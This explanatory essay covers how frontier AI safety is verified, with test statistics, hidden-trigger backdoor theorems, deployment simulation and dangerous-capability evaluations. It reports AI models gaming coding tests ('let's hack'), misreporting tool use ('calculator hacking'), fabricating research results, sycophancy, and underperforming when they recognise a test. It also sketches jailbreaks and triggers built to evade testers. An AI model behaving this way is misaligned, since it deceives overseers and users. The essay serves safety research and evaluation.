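# Verifying the safety of frontier AI systems, and how regulators learn how hard it is

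## What it means to verify that an AI system is safe

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The term covers the models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, together with the tools, instructions and safeguards those models run with. Verifying that such a system is safe means showing that it meets a stated safety requirement. Nobody can yet do this to the standard expected of an airliner or a medicine. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-commissioned review of the evidence, that computer scientists cannot give "robust, quantifiable assurances" against specific harmful behaviours. Meanwhile, legislators have begun to set duties for the companies that build these systems, and agencies have to judge whether the companies meet them.

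*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classifies a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. A system can therefore drop out of the category without changing, as the best systems improve.

### A program that nobody wrote line by line

A frontier system is built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Programmers write the rules for ordinary software, but developers train a neural network by feeding it vast quantities of text, images and other data while an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. After weeks or months of this training, developers refine the network by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass an automated check, and penalising the rest.

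Training an AI system produces a file of billions or trillions of numbers. No line in it says "do not help with burglary", so an inspector cannot check for that rule by reading the file. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

The network, or model, is only part of what people use. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Developers increasingly turn models into agents by adding software that gives them memory, a browser or control of a computer. A user sets a goal in plain language, and the agent plans the steps and carries them out with little supervision. When a chatbot makes a mistake, it produces text that somebody may ignore, but an agent may delete a file or send a payment to the wrong account.

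### Five words for checking

Suppose a bank wants an agent to answer its customers' email. The agent reads each message, looks up the account and sends a reply. The bank and the developer agree on one requirement: the agent must never disclose a customer's details to anyone else.

An *evaluation* is a designed test. Testers might fill a dummy database with invented customers and send the agent 5,000 emails. In some, a stranger poses as the account holder; in others, an attachment contains hidden instructions to forward the file. The testers then measure how often the agent leaks customer data.

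*Verification* means showing that the agent meets the requirement. The word "never" makes this much harder, because the requirement then covers emails that no tester has thought of. Finding zero leaks across 5,000 emails is evidence that the agent meets the requirement, but the agent could still leak information when handling an email outside that set.

*Validation* means checking whether the bank chose the right requirement. An agent could keep every secret and still advise a pensioner to move her savings to a fraudster. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) use two old engineers' questions to distinguish verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?").

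In an *audit*, people from outside the company would check that the version now answering emails is the one the testers examined. They would read the logs, ask staff what happened to the bad results, and perhaps write 5,000 emails of their own. Bengio and colleagues also use the word for reviews that a company conducts on itself, but an outsider who doubts the company will want an external audit.

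If verification succeeds, the bank's directors have *assurance*, which is justified confidence that the agent is safe enough to answer the bank's mail. The evidence has to persuade them even though they did none of the testing themselves. Because this assurance covers only one use, a hospital that bought the same agent would have to repeat most of the work.

Authors use the word "verification" differently. Brundage and colleagues use it to mean confirming any specific claim, such as how much computing power a developer used for training. An auditor with the right records has a reasonable chance of settling a claim like that. Most of the difficulty lies in verifying a different sort of claim, that the model is safe.

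### Who has to convince whom

The developer trains the model, holds the weights, logs and most of the test results, and earns money from the release. Outside evaluators, including the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, test systems or examine developers' safety work. According to Brundage and colleagues, these evaluators usually get non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

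Government testing institutes are a newer kind of body. When the UK government introduced its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), it argued that only governments can run some national-security tests, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The institute tests systems but does not license them. The trade association techUK (2024) told its members that the institute did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe".

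Legislators write the legal duties and an enforcement agency applies them. In the European Union, legislators passed the AI Act, and the European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models with the help of its AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could request information, seek access to a model or have one recalled. Evidence about a model's safety starts with its developer, which has the most to gain from a favourable reading, and has to reach officials who have very little of it at first.

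### Cannot, would not, cannot be made to

When an official asks whether a system is safe with respect to some harm, the developer can give three quite different answers.

One kind of safety claim is that the system *cannot* cause a particular harm, for example that it is unable to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. To support this claim, testers have to draw out the model's best performance with good prompts, tools and repeated attempts. They often use a version without trained refusals, since refusals hide what the model is able to do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model built for programming, contains a typical comparison. On a test of practical virology, human experts scored 22%, the strongest open model in the comparison scored about 41%, and Code World Model scored roughly the same as the experts.

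A sound capability claim would be the most comfortable kind for a regulator, because users' intentions would hardly matter. But such claims become harder to support as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, in effect replacing the claim that the models cannot give such help with a different argument for safety.

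The developer may say instead that the system *would not* do it. Researchers call this a claim about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The evidence has to come from observing the model in many realistic situations and counting how often the behaviour occurs. The Code World Model team tested one propensity, whether the model gives answers that contradict what it has learned. A test of peak ability would miss this, since a model can state a fact correctly when asked directly and misstate it elsewhere.

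OpenAI ran into a propensity problem in April 2025. Casper and Mindermann recount that its evaluations reportedly failed to catch how sycophantic a version of GPT-4o had become, and that the model then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm, without anyone attacking or tricking it. Evidence about propensity also depends on the test resembling real use, and it is weaker if the model can tell the two apart.

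The remaining answer is that the system *cannot be made to* do it, a claim that rests on safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes misuse safeguards as technical measures that stop users from eliciting harmful information or actions. To test them, skilled people and automated tools try to get past the refusals and filters. These tests need the safeguards switched on, whereas capability tests work best with them off, so a single run cannot support claims about both safeguards and capability. Attackers often succeed. Casper and Mindermann cite one competition that produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 commercial systems, and researchers have bypassed some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A failed attack tells testers more about how the safeguards handle that attack than about how they would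 handle a different one.

The bank could pursue any of the three. It could give the agent access only to the account of the customer who has logged in, so that it cannot reveal anyone else's details. It could give the agent access to every account and rely on its discretion. Or it could add filters and hire people to try to fool them. The first option is by far the easiest to verify, because an engineer can inspect ordinary access-control software, but the agent can do less. This option limits the system without making the model itself less capable. European rules take such limits into account. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, developers who follow the code must consider a model's capabilities, its propensities and its "affordances", such as its access to tools.

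### The missing specification

Verification needs a requirement to check against, which engineers call a specification. For a bridge, this could be a load limit in tonnes for a given span, with a given safety margin. For a frontier system, the natural counterpart would be "does no serious harm in any use", but there is no agreed formal statement of that. It would need a list of harms, a threshold for "serious", some limit on "any use", and a rule for sharing responsibility between the system and its user. People disagree about every item. Exact mathematical specifications do exist for much narrower software.

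Developers have partly filled the gap with long prose documents, which they publish as model "specifications" or "constitutions". But training relies on measurable proxies for what these documents describe. A chatbot rewarded for answers that users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions. In another case that Casper and Mindermann describe, an AI system wrote "let's hack" and then found ways to pass its programming tests without solving the problems. The system met its specification as judged by those tests alone, but the specification was wrong. This is a failure of validation, and no further verification against the same tests would have exposed it.

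Safety also depends on things outside the model. Standard risk management begins by defining the system's intended use, foreseeable misuse and boundary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds all of these hard to settle for a technology that other companies retrain, connect to their own tools and resell. A model is often more likely to comply with harmful requests when it runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, models retrained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

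The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, applies to providers of models rather than to AI systems. Signatories nonetheless accept that their assessments should take in the system's architecture, the other software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, "as reasonably foreseeable". When a product is meant for almost any use, the scope of the assessment depends heavily on what counts as reasonably foreseeable.

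A complete specification is arguably unnecessary. The bank managed with a single sentence, and the European code names four risks that developers must assess by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control over the AI; and harmful manipulation. Assessing one harm at a time is probably the only practical approach, and it gives a regulator something definite to ask about. But a system can pass on all four and hurt people in a fifth way, and even a single named harm can be hard to define.

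Cybersecurity is the clearest case. A user might paste in a web server's code and ask the model to find a flaw and write a working program that exploits it. A defender would want this to confirm that the flaw is real and test the repair, while an attacker would use it to break in. Their requests may be identical, and so may the best answers. A requirement that mentions only the model's inputs and outputs would then have to permit both or forbid both.

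Both choices have drawbacks. According to Casper and Mindermann, new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, which helps defenders who fix them before attackers exploit them. They also note that attackers used an Anthropic model in 2025 for a largely automated set of cyberattacks.

A developer could write a precise rule, such as "never produce a working exploit", and testers could check it, but the model would turn defenders away. The developer could instead serve only people who prove that they defend the software in question. Much of the verification would then concern the identity check, and nothing in the model would stop an approved user from misusing its answers. Or the model could explain flaws but refuse to weaponise them, though an attacker could then split the job into innocent-looking pieces and ask for each one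 separately. Testing cannot determine how much defensive work to give up for how much protection, so somebody has to decide.

### What aircraft and drug regulators can rely on

Aviation and nuclear regulators have numerical limits on risk that AI regulators lack. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues compare these limits with the practice of frontier developers, who mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra protection. Such a threshold indicates that harm is possible but not how likely it is, which also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people are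 trying to cause the harm.

Some developers instead assess how much risk a new model adds relative to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model. If every company does this, total risk can rise even though each comparison looks acceptable.

Engineers calculate the aviation figure from the physics of the aircraft, the known failure rates of its parts and the independence of its backups, because a billion flight-hours would take about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The design then stays largely fixed, and accident investigators correct the estimates over decades. Engineers can't do the same calculation for a neural network, because it has no parts like pumps or valves with known failure rates.

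Medicine is the more encouraging comparison. Regulators have approved drugs that scientists poorly understood, because trials showed that the drugs helped and did acceptably little harm. Not understanding a model's internals therefore doesn't by itself make it impossible to verify that the model is safe. Casper and Mindermann suggest testing AI systems in a similar way, with small controlled field tests that expand in stages. But a drug trial tests one unchanging molecule, at a stated dose, for a stated condition, in patients who resemble those who will later take it. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change so often that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Some users also deliberately search for inputs that will make the system fail.

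None of the older industries started out with these advantages. Brundage and colleagues point out that independent oversight of cars, aircraft and food often began only after major disasters. Regulators learned much of what they now know by studying failures. People wary of strict approval rules can fairly say that early aircraft would not have met today's standard either. Advocates of strict approval answer that learning from accidents is a bad approach for a technology used in so many sectors at once. Both sides have only a short record of failures to work with, much of it from models that companies have since replaced, so they have to rely mostly on test results.

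## How much a clean test record can prove

If the bank's email agent gets through all 5,000 test messages without a leak, the directors can use a short calculation to put an upper limit on how often it leaks, but they can't conclude that it never does. An agent that leaks once in every 100,000 emails would pass the same test 95 times out of 100.

### The rule of three

Let p be the unknown chance that the agent fails any one test, and assume that the tests are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of passing a single test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be a remarkable fluke. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, which means that they reject any value of p that would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty. The largest value they keep is the one for which

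(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this formula the rule of three, and it works well for more than about 30 trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a complication they have never seen cannot happen.

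For the bank, 3/5,000 is 0.06%. If customers send 20,000 emails a day, the clean record is compatible with as many as 12 leaks a day. A large AI service could have many more failures. The table below assumes a billion requests a day.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
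| 3,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. How much 300,000 failures would matter also depends on what counts as a failure, since leaking 300,000 bank records is far more serious than giving 300,000 clumsy answers.

The 95% is also easy to misread. It describes how often the method works over many uses. If twenty developers each tested a system whose failure rate was exactly at the limit, on average one of them would have a clean record, and that developer would have a strong incentive to publish it.

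### A million years on test

Engineers faced this problem long before frontier AI systems existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a flight-control system would have to run in testing before one failure could be expected. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would have to run for ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testing ten copies at once would cut this to about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would still take about 114 years.

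Software makers usually hope to do better by fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as testers removed the first six bugs. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the aviation target after 23 bugs, but the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

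Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why testing and fixing a program brings diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

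They also consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will survive another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so the observer needs to see a thousand hours without failure to give the program even odds of surviving another thousand, and a billion hours to give it even odds of surviving another billion. An observer can start with well-founded confidence in the program, but then the test adds little. Someone who wants even odds of a million hours after a thousand-hour test has to believe in the million hours more or less from the start.

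A developer's track record could supply some of that confidence. If all n of its past products met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its own. After ten safe releases, the eleventh would therefore still have a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Even that figure assumes that the eleventh resembles the others, which is generous because new AI models are often more capable than their predecessors.

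AI testers have one big advantage over aircraft engineers, which is that a developer can run thousands of copies of a language model at once. Butler and Finelli thought that costs would rarely allow more than ten copies of a flight-control system on test. They also noted an exception to their result. If a system receives one input a day in service, and testers can run an input through it in a tenth of a second, they could reach the one-in-a-billion region in about 16 months. A large company can easily afford a million tests of a chatbot.

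Somebody then has to judge a million answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The doubt was now whether testers could trust their equipment and their method for telling right outputs from wrong ones. In AI testing, the judge is often another AI model. If it detects only half of all failures, the upper limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it.

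Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea that their 1993 paper sets a fixed limit on how reliable anyone can show software to be, although other engineers often cite it for one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They argue that it would be absurd to apply the same limit to a nuclear shutdown system, which may have a few lines of code, and an air-traffic network, which may have millions.

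### 275 million miles

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They used the exact form of the rule of three, n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where n is the number of miles driven without a death, C is the required confidence and R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death. At 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

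That figure applies only if the car kills no one during the test. Measuring a realistic death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a test with no injuries would need to cover only about four million miles.

That distance now looks more achievable. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its own data show 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. In a separate comparison over about 50 million driverless miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash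 less often than people*).

This is strong evidence, but Waymo gathered it by carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody could drive that far before putting the cars on sale. Waymo's figures also combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't settle the original question about deaths. They do suggest a sensible alternative, which is to measure a more common harm that goes along with the rare one and expand in stages while monitoring the results. For an AI system, that approach is fine if people can recover from the early failures, but it's a poor way to learn whether a model will help someone release a pathogen.

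### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All these calculations rest on three premises, and AI testing strains every one of them.

One premise is that the tests are independent. Evaluators often write a few hundred scenarios and generate variants by changing names, places and wording. If 10,000 prompts come from 100 templates, and the model treats all the variants of a template alike, the evaluators have in effect run only 100 tests. Their upper limit on the failure rate is then 3%, a hundred times higher than the 0.03% they might report. Real test sets fall somewhere between fully independent and fully redundant, but the number of prompts nearly always overstates the evidence.

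Multiplying the failure rates of two protections can understate the risk that both fail. If a model wrongly complies with one harmful request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one harmful output in 1,000, multiplying gives one in a million, but only if the two fail independently. Aircraft designers use this calculation for backup parts. It doesn't work as well for software, where Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams fail together far more often than chance would predict. Some inputs are hard, and an input that makes one program fail is more likely than average to make the other fail. A request in an obscure dialect, for example, could well get past both the model's training and the filter.

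The tests must also resemble real use. A product's failure rate depends on the environment it's used in, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for converting the rate in one environment into the rate in another. Chatbot users write in hundreds of languages, paste in whole books and ask for things that no tester would think of. Attackers who find an input that works use it repeatedly, so a failure that random testing would produce once in ten million tries happens every day. A model may also detect that it's being tested and behave differently.

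Finally, the system has to stay the same. In a message that Jones quoted on a mailing list for safety engineers (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025), Lorenzo Strigini defended the RAND conclusion and said that the inference assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". AI systems change often, and even a repair breaks the assumption. A team that finds one failure in 10,000 tests and fixes it can't simply count the other 9,999 as clean tests of the new version, because the fix may have introduced a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, testing can give confidence in a fix only if the software then runs for a long time without a failure.

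### When the tests rarely touch the danger

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses theorems about a simple imaginary model to show how badly a mismatch between tests and use can undermine a safety evaluation. The model has a hidden switch. On most inputs the switch is off, and the model's outputs are identical to those of a safe model. Certain inputs, called triggers, turn the switch on and make the model behave badly. The tester has black-box access, which means seeing only inputs and outputs.

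The share of test inputs that are triggers is ε (epsilon), and the share of inputs in real use that are triggers is δ (delta). Problems arise when δ is much larger than ε, which can happen without any deceit by the model. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and then driven in a place where it snows all the time.

In m random tests, the expected number of triggers is mε. The theorems concern the case mε = O(1), where this number stays below some fixed bound even as m grows. The worst situation is mε far below 1, because the tests will then probably never turn the switch on. The chance that all m tests miss it is (1 − ε)ᵐ. Running ln(1/η)/ε tests is enough to give at least a 1 − η (eta) chance of hitting a trigger. With ε at one in 1,000, that comes to 2,996 tests for 95% and 4,606 for 99%. Since ln(1/0.05) is very close to 3, the 95% figure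 is about 3/ε, which is the rule of three solved for the number of tests.

Suppose that one test input in a million is a trigger, that 2% of real requests are triggers, and that every triggered output does harm. If a developer runs 10,000 tests, the expected number of triggers among them is 0.01, so the model has a 99% chance of a clean record. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below 0.03%. The true rate in use is 2%, about 67 times that limit, or 20 million failures a day at a billion requests a day. The developer would need about three million tests of the same kind for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. About 150 real requests would give the same chance.

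The developer cannot solve this problem by analyzing the 10,000 results differently. A safe model and the unsafe one produce the same record 99% of the time, so an estimate that is right for one is wrong for the other. A guess of 1%, halfway between them, is off by one percentage point in both cases. Srivastava proves that every method of estimation has an average error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ on whichever of the two models it estimates less accurately, where L is the difference in harm between triggered and ordinary outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example, that minimum is about half a percentage point.

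Testers can choose their questions instead of drawing them at random, and follow up on anything suspicious. To cover such testers, Srivastava imagines that a hash function, a formula whose outputs look random, scatters triggers across all possible inputs. Every question then has the same chance ε of hitting a trigger, however carefully the tester picks it. But scattered triggers are, on average, just as rare in real use as in testing, so the guaranteed error shrinks to (εL/4)(1 − mε), less than one in a million in the example. This theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a persistent tester will overlook a *large* danger.

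Srivastava uses cryptography to make the trigger work like a password that only someone with a secret key can feasibly produce. An attacker with the key could activate the trigger at will, while testers could try for years without finding it. The result depends on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography, and it fails if testers can run the function that the model uses to check the password. It applies much better to sabotage than to flaws that arise by accident in training.

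A more hopeful theorem applies to testers who can inspect the model's internals. They have a probe that reads the network's activity and reports whether the switch is on. The probe's quality, γ (gamma), is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of ordinary inputs it correctly clears, minus 1, so a coin toss scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. Testers can estimate the risk in use to within r, with a probability of at most η of a larger error, if they have 18 ln(12/η)/(γ²r²) samples. For a probe that catches 85% of triggers and clears 95% of ordinary inputs, about 1.5 million samples are enough to estimate the risk to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, however rare triggers are in the tests.

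However, the theorem assumes that the testers have samples of real use. If they can recognise a harmful output when they see one, they can reach the same accuracy without the probe by checking the outputs from about 18,000 real requests, according to a standard bound. A probe is therefore useful mainly when the harm doesn't show in the output.

It is unclear how far these results apply to actual models. Srivastava writes that the bounds concern worst-case constructions and don't imply that typical trained models contain such switches. The assumption that the model behaves perfectly whenever the switch is off is especially strong. A real model that gives dangerous help in one odd context will probably give some partial help in similar contexts, which a good tester can use to find the dangerous one. Still, the example with random tests requires only a kind of request that users make often and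 testers seldom make. Anyone who infers safety from a clean record needs a separate argument that the tests resemble real use.

### Getting more out of each test

One modest remedy is for evaluators to report error bars, which stop people from reading too much into small differences. Suppose one model fails 20 times in 10,000 independent tests and another fails 30 times. The 95% interval for the failure rate is about 0.11% to 0.29% for the first model and 0.19% to 0.41% for the second, and a difference of this size could easily be luck. Error bars don't correct for tests that fail to resemble real use, because the calculation takes the test set as given.

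Instead of sampling at random, evaluators can also search for failures deliberately, with software that generates thousands of prompts and follows up on the ones that almost cause a failure. This kind of search can find in an afternoon a failure that random testing would take years to find, but it can't easily show how often the failure will occur in use. Users may never encounter a failure that took the software a million attempts to find, or they may encounter it daily. If the search finds nothing, the software may only have tried the wrong prompts.

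A third remedy uses information that a pass-or-fail score leaves out. A model may refuse a dangerous request a thousand times in a row even though the probabilities it assigns to its possible replies imply that it would comply once in 50,000 attempts. Evaluators who can compute those probabilities can rank their prompts by how likely each is to cause a failure, plot how the highest probability rises as they add prompts, and extend the curve to the number of prompts that real users will send. This is useful because even a clean record then contains evidence about rare failures. But the method is extrapolation, like the bug-removal curves that Butler and Finelli examined. It depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the data, and it would not detect a perfectly hidden switch.

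### Replaying real conversations

The mismatch between tests and use would mostly disappear if developers could test a new model on the requests it will receive. OpenAI comes close with a method it calls deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The team takes recent conversations that users had with an older model, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off just after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Other AI models then search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds, and the team uses the counts to forecast how often those kinds will occur after release. If OpenAI releases the model, the team repeats the measurements on real traffic to check the forecasts.

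The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about the use of tools. They compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's existing sets of "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. There were 13 cases where both methods applied and the true rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the challenging prompts did so in 7, about as good as chance.

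Predicting the size of a rate was harder. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real figure. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and simulation did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay where it had been under the previous model. Simulation was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories, and the statistical test that the team had chosen in advance found no overall advantage. Simulation did better when the rate had really changed. It was more accurate in 8 of those 11 cases, which are the ones a safety team most needs to know about.

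The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums but acts as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They trace most of their large errors to technical differences between the simulation and the live product. Changes in what users asked mattered less, since with a perfect copy of the live software the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Engineers can fix the technical differences, and the team says it has since dealt with the suspected main cause. Still, it is sobering that a software mismatch was enough to hide most of a problem even though the simulation used real users' messages.

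The automated search did better with the same behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later found it by running the search on a simulated release of that model. The team claims only that the search succeeded once, with a fairly common behaviour.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because an unreleased model with access to live systems might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools with plausible responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. At first, a judge model asked to pick the real session from each pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, and records of earlier tool responses, that rose to 49.5%, so the judge could no longer tell the two apart.

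OpenAI also used deployment simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the highest rate of misbehaviour in OpenAI's published safety report was 0.00251, or about one in 400. This is the share of coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees in which the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service or making up research results. It is not a failure rate for the general public, who use the model for other things and supervise it differently. A rate this high is easy to detect, since 1,200 representative tasks give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

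Outsiders can't repeat most of this work because, as OpenAI acknowledges, user conversations are private and developers usually can't share them. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. An outside evaluator could get a rough ranking of common problems this way, though the comparison covered only OpenAI's models and chat.

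A simulation of one million conversations will probably miss very rare failures. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in it, yet would happen about 100 times a day in a service that handles a billion conversations daily. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the riskier kinds of conversation more heavily and correcting for the extra sampling afterwards. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 concerns dangerous viruses, and the team replays 100,000 of those without a failure. The rule of three puts an upper limit of three in 100,000 on the failure rate within that group, and so limits its contribution to all traffic to three in a billion. Ordinary sampling would need a billion clean conversations to establish the same limit. However, the method helps only with dangers that somebody has thought to put in a group, and old conversations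 may never trigger an ability that only the new model has.

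## What tests of abilities and safeguards can show

To find out whether a new model could break into a company's network, testers have to give it that task or a similar one. Researchers call this a dangerous-capability evaluation. If the model succeeds, the testers know it can do at least that much, but they learn less from a failure, because the model might have succeeded with better tools, a larger budget or different instructions.

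### From a threat to a threshold

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained how it builds these evaluations. It starts with a threat scenario, which describes who wants to cause the harm, how they would do it and what stops them now. For example, a criminal gang may have stolen one employee's password but lack the skill to use that employee's computer to take control of the whole network. A model that supplied the skill would remove the obstacle. AISI wrote that without detailed scenarios it could not translate test results into assessments of risk.

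Testers can't have a model attack a real company, so they build proxy tasks that need the same skills. In a capture-the-flag challenge, they hide a "flag" in a computer system, and the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve it. A cyber range is a larger proxy, a simulated network in which the model has to chain many steps together. One AISI range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack that ends with full control of a company's network. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

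The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. AISI bypasses any safeguards, tries different prompts and settings, gives the model extra training, and adds scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and retry failed steps. It tunes on different tasks from those in the final test, since reusing them could make the score overstate what the model can do.

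Scoring is easy when the model either captures the flag or doesn't. For open-ended answers, such as a plan for a laboratory experiment, scoring requires human experts or another AI model with a marking scheme that experts have checked. AISI also prefers to give partial credit, because a model that completes 30 of 32 steps has failed but is much closer to success than one that completes three.

Finally, someone must decide what score should trigger action. AISI aims to settle this before testing begins. Developers publish their own thresholds, usually in words. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Two careful evaluators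 could look at the same results and disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened".

AISI acknowledged in 2024 that its elicitation was still a long way from what a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

### When a model fails the test

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that failing every task in a cyber evaluation doesn't show that a model can't help anyone attack a company. To conclude that, its developer needs several premises besides the score, and each is open to doubt.

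The tasks have to cover the ways the harm could happen. AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is a poor guide to the others. An attacker may also use a method that no tester thought of.

A low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the testers drew out its best performance. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw, in a set of security tests called CyberSecEval 2. When researchers on another project gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

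Test results also depend on how many tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, evaluators let the model use. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

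The model also has to have tried, since a model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose.

Attackers must also be no better than the testers at getting results from the model. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state, and that much of the advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights. Cost is not much of an obstacle for attackers. According to The Decoder, AISI found that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download.

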